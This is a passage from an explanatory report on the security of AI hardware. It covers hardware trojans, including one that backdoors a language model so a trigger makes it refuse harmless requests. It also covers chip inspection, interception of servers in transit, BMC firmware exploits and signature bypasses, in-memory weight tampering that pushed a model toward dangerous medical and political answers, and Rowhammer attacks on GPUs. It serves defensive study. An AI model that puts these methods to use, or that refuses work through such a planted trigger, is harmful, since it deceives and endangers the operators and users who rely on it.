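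In November 2026, Amgain, Paria and colleagues extended the method to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* In one test, the trigger made a model with 3 billion parameters refuse harmless requests. It refused 99.92 percent of them with the trojan active and 3.31 percent without it, and the latter was about the same as the unaltered model's rate. Attacks on a model with 70 billion parameters succeeded 78 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the task. The trigger can be a word that the model itself produces, so filtering what users type would not always prevent the attack.

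The hardware part of this experiment was much smaller. The researchers added the circuit to an FPGA design for a model with only 260,000 parameters. The circuit added four logic elements and six one-bit storage cells, and raised estimated power from 10.294 to 10.301 watts. These figures are of little help in estimating how much extra hardware and power the attack would need in a chip that runs a model thousands of times larger.

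None of the three attacks used a GPU. Amgain and colleagues excluded commercial GPUs because they were studying custom chips for small devices, where one supplier may prepare both the model and the hardware and so know exactly which signals to monitor. The owner of a data-centre GPU can change the model at any time, and software decides where each weight goes in memory and which core processes it. This would make it hard to design a trojan, fixed in silicon, that locates the right numbers. Warnecke and colleagues made their trojan programmable, which helps, but the attacker must then gain access a second time, after the chip is in use.

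### Testing and measuring a finished chip

Functional testing, which manufacturers already use to find defects, gives a chip many inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. It works well when a trojan has altered something the chip is supposed to do. But Levine explains that it is poor at finding functions that a trojan has added, because the tester has no description of them to guide the choice of inputs.

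Testing every possible trigger is impractical. Suppose a trojan activates when one particular 64-bit number appears on a set of wires. There are about 18.4 billion billion such numbers, so trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Testing a thousand identical chips in parallel would cut this to seven months, but the attacker could cancel that gain by making the trigger ten bits longer.

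A defender who has the design can look for suspicious parts without guessing the trigger. Some tools search for wires that almost never change value, since a rare trigger usually needs one. Amgain and colleagues argue that these tools would miss their trojan, because it combines several ordinary comparisons, each true about half the time. In a simulation with 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs, the payload never activated.

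Another approach is to measure how much power a chip uses, or how long signals take to cross it, and compare the results with those of a chip known to be clean. Such a "golden" chip is hard to obtain, and if the trojan was already in the design, every chip has it. Normal variation between chips also hides small differences. According to Becker and colleagues, these comparisons typically cannot detect a trojan more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip.

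By that rule, the Xilinx trojan would be large enough to detect, if anyone had a clean accelerator for comparison. The 0.01 percent trojan in *HAMLOCK* is at the limit. Detection is much harder in a GPU. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so the threshold of one ten-thousandth is about 8 million. A trojan with a few thousand transistors would be far below that, although measuring one region at a time could improve the odds of detecting it.

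### Examining the circuits with an electron microscope

A scanning electron microscope can show a chip's circuits. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested this method on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations. One group made ten changes to each chip, and a second group had to find them.

The chips were genuine. All About Circuits reported that the first group simulated trojans by changing the layout files. The second group then compared photographs of the chip with the altered file. This is a sensible way to test detection without paying to manufacture trojans, but the changes did not have to be useful to an attacker.

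The second group ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, then took thousands of photographs, each covering a small part of that layer. Software compared each cell, a standard block of a few transistors, with the cell at the same position in the layout. Some changes put a working cell where the layout had only filler, and others replaced one working cell with another.

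| Chip generation | Cells examined | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

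The software found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced most of the false alarms. Dust and debris caused many of these. Ruhr University Bochum reported in *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that the team hoped to catch the missed changes with specialised microscopes, cleaner conditions and machine learning.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same photographs to find out whether poor images were to blame. They concentrated on vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright dots. They combined up to 50 examples of each kind of cell to remove most of the noise, leaving a clean pattern of dots. Their method found all the original changes, including the three the first study missed, and gave fewer false alarms on three of the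 four chips.

But some cells with different functions had identical dot patterns. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. An inverter, for example, flips its input, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. The 2023 test used random changes, but an attacker who deliberately swapped two matching cells could escape detection even if photographs of this kind were perfect.

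To see what such swaps could achieve, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small open-source processor called Ibex. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the check on a program's privileges always pass. They did not manufacture either version. Because the trojan had no trigger, a test that tried a forbidden operation would have exposed it. A trojan that was harder to detect would need more swaps.

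A designer can make swaps visible by telling the design software not to use the lookalike cells. Excluding the five pairs from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by just 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. This defence works only against swapped cells. Special microscope techniques can also show changed dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use over a whole chip.

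### From a square millimetre to a GPU

The 28-nanometre chip had an area of just under one square millimetre and took about 36 hours to photograph. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so at the same rate one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years. Software with the original error rate would wrongly flag about 300,000 cells, which somebody would have to check. Better software would reduce the false alarms, and several microscopes would shorten the wait. However, the H100's manufacturing process is several generations newer, so its features are smaller and would need more detailed photographs.

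Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink. They had only one chip at 28 nanometres and none with smaller features, so this is only a prediction about GPUs.

The inspection also destroys the chip. If the foundry used altered masks, every chip made with them contains the trojan, so inspecting one sample can reveal it. But a clean sample doesn't rule out that someone swapped a few of the other chips during shipping. Methods that leave the chip intact are less practical because X-ray images with enough detail require a particle accelerator and infrared images are too coarse.

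A defender could focus on photographing the most sensitive circuits. Those that check firmware signatures or keep programs' memory apart would be especially useful for an attacker to alter, and they probably occupy a small part of a GPU. Photographing five square millimetres would take about eight days at the 2023 rate. A defender could also compare the GPU's identical cores, since two copies of the same circuit should look and behave alike. Most of this work requires the chip's layout, though. Nvidia could check what its foundries deliver, but a customer would have to trust Nvidia's design and its word about the result.

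### Why an attacker might choose another method

A trojan's great advantage to an attacker is that no software update can remove it. Warnecke and colleagues think that governments and multinational companies could manage such an attack. But the attacker must commit to it long before knowing who will buy the chip or what it will run. A trojan in the masks goes into thousands or millions of GPUs. Most of these are of no interest to the attacker, but somebody might examine any one of them and find the trojan. The attacker also cannot correct a mistake in the trojan once the chips are made.

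An attacker can get most of what they could want from a GPU through software, as the 2025 container flaw illustrated. Even one who wants to tamper with the hardware physically can wait until the chip is on a board, and then target a single customer.

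## How could a GPU server be tampered with?

An attacker can add a part to a finished server, alter its firmware or steal the manufacturer's code-signing keys. All three have happened to ordinary computers and network equipment, but the evidence about GPU servers comes mostly from laboratory research.

### Interception in transit

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has secretly opened equipment on its way to customers and planted spying tools in it. An internal document from June 2010 describes the method. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the document, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in *No Place to Hide* (2014). The agency diverted shipments of servers, routers and other network devices to a secret site, where staff opened the boxes, installed a "beacon" that would report back to the NSA, then repacked the devices and sent them on. A photograph shows staff opening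 a Cisco carton. In one case the beacon sent no signal for several months, then connected to the NSA and gave it a way into the network.

The document does not specify whether the beacons were extra parts or altered firmware. A catalogue of NSA tools that Der Spiegel published in December 2013 includes both kinds of tampering. One entry is a small hardware implant for two Dell server models. The installer had to remove the motherboard and attach the implant to the board's debugging contacts, where it kept the agency's software in place.

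Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later began sending equipment for some sensitive customers to decoy addresses. Decoy addresses make it harder for an interceptor to tell which box to open, but they don't prevent tampering at the factory.

None of these documents mentions GPUs, which were rare in data centres in 2010. But GPU servers pass through the same kinds of warehouses and carriers, so an agency could intercept them the same way.

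### The disputed Supermicro implants

In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* that Chinese military agents had planted tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards at contractors' factories in China. The article said the chips were about the size of a grain of rice and were connected to the baseboard management controller (BMC), through which they could let in code from outside. It cited 17 unnamed people and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple.

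Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that outside investigators had tested a sample of its boards, including the type the article described, and found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist quoted in the article, said afterwards that the attack closely resembled hypothetical examples he had given the reporter, and that the story had not made sense to him.

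Bloomberg stood by its reporting and returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, which drew on accounts from more than 50 people and was in large part about firmware. Bloomberg said that the Pentagon had found in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending data to China because of code hidden in their start-up firmware, and that intruders had reached Intel's network in 2014 through a Supermicro update site. It also said that US officials had kept their investigation secret to study the attackers. Supermicro called the article a mixture of disparate and inaccurate allegations.

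Such an implant is possible. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a prototype on a Supermicro board. It changed the BMC's firmware as the BMC read it from its storage chip. In 2019 Monta Elkins used tools costing less than $200 to hide a $2 chip, about 5 millimetres across, inside a Cisco firewall. When the firewall started, the chip impersonated an administrator and gave outsiders access to the device.

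But no independent researcher has examined one of the boards that Bloomberg described. Official secrecy could explain why the government has published nothing, but it is a weaker explanation for why none of the almost 30 companies, their employees or later owners of the servers has produced a board, a photograph of a real implant or a copy of its code. The reports therefore remain allegations. Supermicro now sells many of the servers that hold Nvidia's GPUs, and the recent criminal cases involving its servers are about smuggling, not implants.

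### How signatures protect firmware

Altering firmware requires no added hardware, and an attacker can often do it over a network. The main defence is a digital signature. The maker runs the firmware through a function that produces a short number, the hash, and signs the hash with a private key. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the hash. Before installing an update, the device computes the hash itself and uses the matching public key, which it holds, to check the hash against the signature.

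Secure boot repeats this kind of check whenever the machine starts. Code that nobody can rewrite checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. On recent Nvidia GPUs, the FSP starts this chain. The host's CPU and the BMC each need their own chain, and a weakness in either can let an intruder in even if the GPU's checks work.

A valid signature shows who signed the firmware, but not whether the firmware is safe. An old version with a known flaw still has its original signature, so a device also needs to reject older versions. Signing also fails to protect devices if outsiders get the private key. In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported that manufacturers had shipped hundreds of computer models with test keys from AMI, a large firmware supplier, even though the keys were labelled "DO NOT TRUST". One of the private keys had leaked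 online. Anyone with that key and enough access to an affected computer could bypass Secure Boot, which checks the program that loads the operating system.

### Why the BMC has such reach

The BMC has its own network connection, so administrators can use it to repair a server that will not start. According to Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, they can see the server's screen, type on its keyboard, change its start-up settings and install firmware. An intruder who controls the BMC can do the same. Security software on the host is unlikely to detect the intruder, because the BMC runs outside the host's operating system.

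Altered BMC firmware is also hard to remove. Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the disk, but not the motherboard chips that store the BMC's firmware and the firmware that starts the host. If the BMC installs its own updates, malicious firmware can fake the installation of a clean version and stay in place.

| Where the malicious code is | Does reinstalling the operating system remove it? | What does remove it? |
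|---|---|---|
| Host's disk, including the GPU driver and GSP firmware files | Usually | A clean installation |
| Host's start-up firmware | No | Rewriting its storage chip |
| BMC firmware | No | Rewriting its storage chip, from outside if the BMC can't be trusted |
| A part on the board | No | Removing the part or replacing the board |

This matters most for "bare-metal" clouds, where a customer rents a whole physical server and the operator later rents it to someone else. In 2019 researchers at Eclypsium, a firmware security company, rented such a server from IBM's cloud. They changed a single harmless bit in the BMC's firmware, added a user account to the BMC and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, IBM had removed the account, but the changed bit was still there. Eclypsium named the weakness Cloudborne and warned that a malicious customer could use it to leave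 an implant that survives both a change of tenant and a reinstalled operating system. IBM responded by rewriting the BMC firmware of every returned server before renting it out again.

Criminals or spies have also hidden malware in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC). In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware it had found in the management firmware of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The malware repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. It also blocked firmware updates while displaying the new version number, so administrators thought the updates had succeeded. The case shows that BMC implants exist outside the laboratory, although it did not involve GPUs.

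Nvidia's eight-GPU Hopper boards have a management controller, the HMC, in addition to the server's BMC. GBHackers (2025) reported a flaw that let a BMC administrator take over the HMC. According to the article, an attacker could then run code on the GPUs, disable them permanently or steal model weights. Nvidia has fixed the flaw.

### Nvidia's study of BMC firmware

Nvidia's offensive security team tested how well AMI's BMC firmware, which many server makers use, would resist an attacker. The team had no source code, so it reverse-engineered the compiled firmware. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. Alexander Tereshkin and Adam Zabrocki presented the results at the DEF CON conference in 2023.

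Some of the flaws were in how the BMC checked logins. It compared a username with the correct one character by character and stopped at the first difference. A guess that began correctly therefore took slightly longer to reject, and the researchers could work out a valid name by measuring these delays. With that name, they could exploit a weakness known since 2013 in the management protocol to obtain a hash of the password, then test likely passwords against it on their own computer. The BMC also encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys next to them.

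These methods still required a guessable password or an existing login, but another flaw required neither. The login code copied a visitor's data into a fixed-size space without checking its length, so overlong data could overwrite nearby memory and make the BMC run the attacker's code. Nvidia found that the firmware lacked several protections standard elsewhere, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses and refusing to run code from areas meant for data. Birman and Schneider's automatic diversity depends on the first of these protections, so this widely used product lacked the usual remedy for a monoculture.

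The team then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the start-up settings and gain control of the host's operating system without a password. Secure Boot was off on that machine, but the team also showed by experiment that the BMC could switch it off by writing directly to the storage chip that holds the host's start-up settings. An operator who relies on Secure Boot to protect the host therefore also relies on the security of the BMC.

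Vulners' *CVE-2022-42275* describes a separate flaw in Nvidia's DGX servers that worked in the opposite direction. Without logging in, the host could send the BMC a command that rewrote the chip containing the host's start-up firmware and bypassed secure boot. An intruder who had broken into the operating system could have used the flaw to turn temporary access into lasting access. Nvidia fixed the flaw in BMC firmware version 00.19.07.

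AMI fixed the vulnerabilities that Nvidia's team reported. Nvidia advises putting BMCs on an isolated network that is unreachable from the internet, updating them promptly, and watching for unexpected logins or firmware changes. Isolation would have kept most outsiders from trying any of these attacks, though not an intruder already inside the management network.

### A BMC flaw that attackers used

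AMI's MegaRAC is the best example of a monoculture in BMC firmware. Eclypsium describes it as the world's leading BMC firmware, present in hundreds of thousands of servers, and points out that data centres tend to buy many machines with the same configuration. One flaw could therefore expose thousands of servers at a single operator. SecurityWeek's *NVIDIA Patches AMI BMC Vulnerabilities Impacting Several Major Vendors* describes nine flaws, one of them critical, in the AMI firmware of Nvidia's DGX servers. The flaws also affected other companies' products.

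A ransomware attack on another company in the supply chain put some of AMI's source code online. Eclypsium used the code to find several vulnerabilities, two of which it disclosed in 2023, and warned that attackers had access to the same code. One of the vulnerabilities let an outsider get past the BMC's login by sending a request that seemed to come from the server itself.

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a similar flaw, CVE-2024-54085, which received the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker who could reach the BMC's management interface could again bypass the login and create an administrator account. From there, according to Eclypsium, they could install malware, alter firmware, restart the server endlessly or damage its components. The company confirmed the flaw on models including HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia GPUs.

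Three months later, on 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Cyber Security News notes that it was reportedly the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue. CISA adds an entry only when it has reliable evidence of exploitation, so the listing is stronger evidence of real attacks than a security company's warning. But the agency did not identify the attackers or the victims, so it is unknown whether any of the attacked servers contained GPUs, or whether the intruders altered firmware or only used the BMC to get in.

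AMI had already released a fix when Eclypsium published the flaw. Each server maker then had to build the fix into its own firmware, and each operator had to install it, which usually means taking the server out of service. Operators whose BMCs were on an isolated network were in much less danger until the fix was installed.

### A signature check that looked in the wrong place

An intruder who breaks into a BMC still has to get past the signature check to replace its firmware. In September 2025 Binarly showed that an intruder could bypass the check on some Supermicro boards.

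The firmware file contained a table that listed which parts of the file the BMC should include in the hash. In 2024, Nvidia's researchers found that an attacker could add entries to this table. The attacker could move the genuine data elsewhere in the file, put malicious code in its place, and add entries pointing to the moved data. The BMC would then hash the genuine data, find that the hash matched Supermicro's signature, and install the malicious code. Supermicro added a check on the table's entries, but Binarly found a way past it (CVE-2025-7937), as well as a related flaw in another board's firmware (CVE-2025-6198). Binarly reported that the second flaw also bypassed the BMC's root of trust, so the altered firmware would pass inspection at each start as well as during installation.

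An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to use either flaw over the network, and that access already gives them control of the server. The flaws let them make that control permanent. In *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, Binarly's researchers call exploitation "trivial" for someone with that access. They also describe a supply-chain attack in which an intruder replaces the files on the server that distributes updates. Customers would then install the malicious firmware themselves, and the BMC would accept it.

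Binarly demonstrated the flaws in the laboratory and did not report any attacks. Supermicro issued new firmware. The repeated repairs justify some caution about signed firmware in general, because the cryptography was sound throughout and the error was in the ordinary code that decided what to check. Buyers cannot easily inspect that code.

### Changing a model's answers in memory

In October 2026 Eclypsium and Nvidia showed what an intruder at this level could do to an AI model by remotely altering a model's weights on an Nvidia computing platform. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the work as a partnership with Nvidia, and the full report is titled *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a second test, it advised a patient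 with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking treatment immediately. Eclypsium said that the attack took less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker first needed access to the server's BMC or its data processing unit (DPU), and certain security settings had to be off. A DPU is a network card with its own processors that handles network and storage traffic in place of the CPU. Like a GPU, it can read and write the host's memory by DMA. An intruder in the DPU could therefore change code and data in that memory without running a program on the host.

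A properly configured IOMMU is meant to restrict this kind of access. Nvidia's spokesperson made a similar point, telling reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. The demonstration is consistent with that, since it shows what could happen to an operator who has left the protections off. Nobody has published a count of how many operators have done so.

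The report's main point is that a model can be changed after it has been checked, because checks normally take place before it runs. The owner can verify a signature on the file, and attestation can confirm that the GPU has genuine firmware, but Nvidia describes attestation as typically a single event at start-up. Once the weights are in memory, a "sufficiently privileged component" can change them, according to the report as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The file on disk remains intact and would pass any later inspection.

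The October attack is a more realistic threat than Warnecke's trojan because it worked with unmodified chips. However, a restart would reload the correct weights, and the attacker would have to repeat the attack.

Hashing the weights in memory again after the attack would have revealed the change. An H100 can read all 80 gigabytes of its memory in about a fortieth of a second, so repeated checks need not take much time. But an intruder with full control of the host could give the checking program the original values or change its result, so the check would have to run on a component that the intruder had not reached.

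Testing the model with questions is less reliable. If an attacker's change affects one question in 10,000, a tester who asks 1,000 random questions has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. A change that affects every question about Taiwan would be easy to find, but only if the tester asked about Taiwan.

An operator could also look for signs of the intruder rather than for altered weights. Comparing the firmware of the DPU and BMC with clean copies would reveal an implant, and logs might contain an unexpected login. The firmware comparison would miss an intruder who logged in with a stolen password and did not change the firmware. Confidential computing would help prevent the attack, though Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks among those it does not cover.

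Eclypsium sells a product that checks the integrity of GPUs, servers and BMCs in AI data centres, so it benefits if customers take this threat seriously. Nvidia announced its own security platform at about the same time. Two independent hardware security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible, and Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA. This is good support for the technical result, but it doesn't show how often attackers would choose this method.

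Attackers may usually have an easier target in the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. The report covered in Geller (2026), *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, considers this the easiest target. The report's examples about Taiwan and chest pain made headlines, but it also describes a less noticeable attack, which makes a coding model choose unsafe components or weaken security checks. Victims would then build the resulting flaws into their own products, where they would remain even after the model's weights were back to normal.

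### Theft from the maker

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and said it had taken about a terabyte of data. It demanded that Nvidia publish its drivers as open source and remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming cards. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had stolen employees' passwords and some proprietary information. The group then published some of the data, including source code and two certificates for signing Windows software.

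Within days, researchers found malware signed with the certificates, including tools for stealing passwords and controlling computers remotely. The two certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. To keep old hardware working, Microsoft had made an exception for certificates issued before the end of July 2015. Malware could therefore run in the core of the operating system as if it were an Nvidia driver, even on a computer without an Nvidia GPU. Administrators could block the certificates, but they had to know about the problem and set up a rule.

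The stolen certificates could not sign GPU firmware, which relies on different keys. Those keys would have been much harder for Nvidia to replace, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained them. A British court later found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks, so a thief doesn't need a government's resources to get deep into Nvidia's network.

In 2023 a ransomware group published data stolen from MSI, an Nvidia board partner that makes motherboards, laptops and graphics cards. The security firm Binarly found keys in the data for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products. The keys were for computers' start-up firmware, not for GPUs, but the theft shows that signing keys can leak from a large hardware company.

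Intruders can also use a maker's signing system without stealing the keys. In 2019 the security company Kaspersky revealed that attackers had used the update service of Asus, another board partner, to distribute malware with valid Asus signatures. At least 57,000 of Kaspersky's customers had installed it. The malware contained a list of about 600 network addresses and carried out its main attack only on computers that matched. Customers received it by following the usual advice to install signed updates from the official source.

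In November 2026 The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, claimed to have breached Nvidia. The claim is unproven, and such groups have a reason to exaggerate, since a company may pay to prevent a leak it believes is coming. The most worrying proof would be a newly made file validly signed with a key that Nvidia's GPUs trust.

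## Can an ordinary program attack a GPU through its memory?

An ordinary program can attack some Nvidia cards by exploiting Rowhammer, a physical weakness in memory chips. By reading its own memory very rapidly, the program can change bits in memory that belongs to other programs. It needs only permission to run calculations on the GPU, whereas the intruders described so far needed a management password, a signing key or physical access to the hardware. Researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer on an Nvidia GPU in 2025, and within a year they had used it to take control of the whole computer. All five attacks described here are demonstrations by researchers on machines they owned or rented.

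### How reading one row changes another

GPU memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read a bit, the memory has to open the whole row that contains it, which slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells lose charge faster. If a program opens the same row often enough, a cell in a neighbouring row can change value, which is called a bit flip. The GPU's memory management unit checks the addresses that programs request, but it doesn't prevent this because the program never requests an address in the neighbouring row.

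Memory cells leak charge even when undisturbed, so the memory regularly refreshes every row. GDDR6, the memory on every card researchers have successfully attacked, does this every 32 milliseconds, and an attack has to succeed between two refreshes of the same row. Hu, Brown and colleagues found in *GDDRHammer* that about 11,000 row openings were typically enough on the cards they tested, compared with about 139,000 in early studies of computer memory. A bank can open a row roughly every 47 nanoseconds, or about 680,000 times in 32 milliseconds, so the ordinary refresh comes far too late to prevent the attack.

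Memory makers therefore added a defence called target row refresh. The chip looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a few rows at a time, so a program can get past the defence by opening many other rows as well. The makers keep the details secret, so researchers have to find out by experiment which access patterns it misses.

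*GPUHammer* (2025) explains why GPUs were harder to attack than ordinary computers: Nvidia does not publish which addresses share a row, GPU memory responds slowly and refreshes more often, and the memory's built-in defence is difficult to study without special test equipment.

### What error-correcting code can repair

Nvidia recommends error-correcting code (ECC) as a defence. The GPU stores a few check bits alongside each piece of data. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of the data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When the GPU reads the data, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the combination of mismatches identifies it, and the GPU flips it back.

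If two bits have flipped, the combination of failed checks should not match any single bit, so the GPU can report the error but not repair it. Three flips are more dangerous because they can produce the same combination as one flip elsewhere. The GPU then flips a fourth bit that was correct, records a successful correction and continues with the wrong data.

Nvidia has not published its error-correcting code. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from experiments that eight check bits protect each 128 bits of data. Detecting every double error in a word of that length would take nine, so the real arrangement may differ somewhat.

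### One flipped bit and a ruined model

In July 2025, a team at the University of Toronto presented GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card from Nvidia's 2020 Ampere generation that is also common in clouds. With error correction (ECC) off, the researchers flipped eight bits in four memory banks. The IOMMU, which restricts a device's access to the host's memory, made no difference because the attack stayed inside the GPU's own memory.

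Eight bit flips were enough to ruin another user's neural network on the same GPU. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a single bit flip reduced a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

One bit can do so much damage because a 16-bit floating-point number stores its digits in one part and its scale in another, called the exponent. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies a small number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That value then dominates the rest of the calculation, whatever picture the model is given.

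Nvidia responded with a security notice in which it urged customers to enable system-level ECC and said that the risk depended on the memory device, platform, design and settings. Enabling ECC was sound advice at the time, because ECC repairs single bit flips and GPUHammer produced very few of them.

The researchers saw no flips on a GeForce RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM. According to the GPUHammer website, they tested few cards because GPU memory is soldered in place and can't be swapped as easily as a computer's memory modules. Their results therefore gave little idea of how many cards were vulnerable.

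### From a page table to the whole computer

Three more attacks followed in the spring of 2026. They changed the page tables rather than a model's weights. Page tables determine what memory each program can access, and Nvidia's GPUs keep them in the same memory as the programs' data, where Rowhammer can reach them.

Each entry in a page table contains the physical address of a block of memory. The attacker flips a bit in one of their own program's entries so that the entry points to a block containing another of the program's page tables. The program can then edit that table to give itself access to any part of the GPU's memory. An entry also specifies whether an address is in the GPU or in the host computer, so the program can try to reach the host's memory in the same way.

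Most bit flips can't be used for this. The flipped bit has to be in the right part of a page-table entry, and the attacker has to be able to place a page table there. Hu and colleagues could use only about 9 percent of their flips, which is why the number of flips matters so much.

In GDDRHammer, Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards. They found bit flips on 16 of the 17 Ampere RTX A6000s, which supports the monoculture argument for this model. They found none on the eight cards from the newer Ada generation. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, with an average of 1,032. The GPUHammer method averaged 44 flips per gigabyte on the same cards.

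With ECC and the IOMMU both off, an ordinary program gained access to all GPU and host memory. Once the researchers had found a suitable bit flip, the attack took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials. They reported it to Nvidia, which again recommended enabling ECC.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues extended the attack to a GeForce card, the RTX 3060. They found 1,171 bit flips on it and 202 on a workstation card, according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). With the IOMMU off, they too gained control of the host. Nvidia's advice to turn on ECC did not help owners of the RTX 3060, which does not offer it.

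The IOMMU would have stopped both attacks from reaching the host, but Schneier notes that it is off by default in the computer's start-up settings. With it on, an attacker could still have read and changed other programs' data in the GPU's memory.

**GPUBreach**, the Toronto team's second attack, worked even with the IOMMU on. Lin and colleagues ran it on an RTX A6000 with ECC off. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to the host memory that the driver has set aside for the GPU. The attackers corrupted data in this memory that the driver trusts, which caused the driver to write outside its proper area and into the core of the operating system. This gave them a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine.

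They also carried out attacks confined to the GPU, reading secret keys that an Nvidia encryption library was using and copying the weights of a language model. In another of these attacks, they changed a single instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80 percent to zero. The models' weights remained correct, so checking them would not have revealed the cause.

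The team reported GPUBreach to Nvidia in November 2025, and then to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice, and Google paid a $600 reward. The driver's excessive trust is a software problem, so an update could close this route to the host, but it would not prevent the bit flips.

### GPUThor

ECC remained an effective defence against all four attacks until August 2026, when the Toronto team published GPUThor. Earlier attacks had spent much of their time on decoy rows. The GPU also often merged a program's repeated requests for the same row into one. Lin and colleagues worked out when this merging happens and when the memory's refresh defence acts, which let them open the non-decoy rows about 6.6 times as often as in GPUHammer.

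Researchers tested four Ampere workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they found between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The highest figure is about two-thirds of the record for ordinary DDR4 computer memory, which is about 550,000.

The extra flips made a takeover much faster. With ECC off and the IOMMU on, the complete attack took between 36 and 72 seconds on each of the four cards, including the search for a usable flip. The GPUHammer method took almost 22 hours on the A6000 and about seven minutes on the A5000, the most vulnerable of the four.

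### Why more flips defeat ECC

ECC fails when two or more flips fall in the same 128-bit word. A short calculation shows how often this should happen by chance.

The team tested four banks of the A5000, which total a quarter of a gigabyte, or about 2.15 billion bits. At 377,552 flips per gigabyte, that is 94,388 flips, which form about 4.45 billion possible pairs. Two flips share a word if the second lands on one of the other 127 bits in the first flip's word, which has a chance of about 1 in 16.9 million. Multiplying the number of pairs by that chance gives 263 double errors. The same reasoning for groups of three gives about 0.5 triple errors.

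Lin and colleagues found 306 double errors and two triple errors. The prediction is also close for the other three cards.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Memory tested | Double errors predicted | Double errors found | Triple errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 0.25 GB | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 0.25 GB | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 0.25 GB | 263 | 306 | 2 |
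| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 0.5 GB | 48 | 53 | 0 |

All four cards had slightly more double errors than predicted, partly because some banks are weaker than others. The A5000's worst bank had 31,797 flips, compared with an average of 23,597, and accounting for that bank alone raises the card's predicted number of double errors to at least 274. Weak cells may also be clustered. The two triple errors are not very surprising, since an average of 0.5 would produce two or more about 9 percent of the time.

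The number of double errors grows with the square of the number of flips. GDDRHammer tested four banks on an A6000 and found 758 flips per gigabyte, about 500 times fewer than GPUThor found on the A5000. At that rate, a quarter of a gigabyte would contain about 0.001 double errors, 250,000 times fewer than at GPUThor's rate, and ECC would have repaired practically every flip. ECC had only ever worked because flips were rare, and it did not become weaker in 2026.

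### Taking over a card with ECC on

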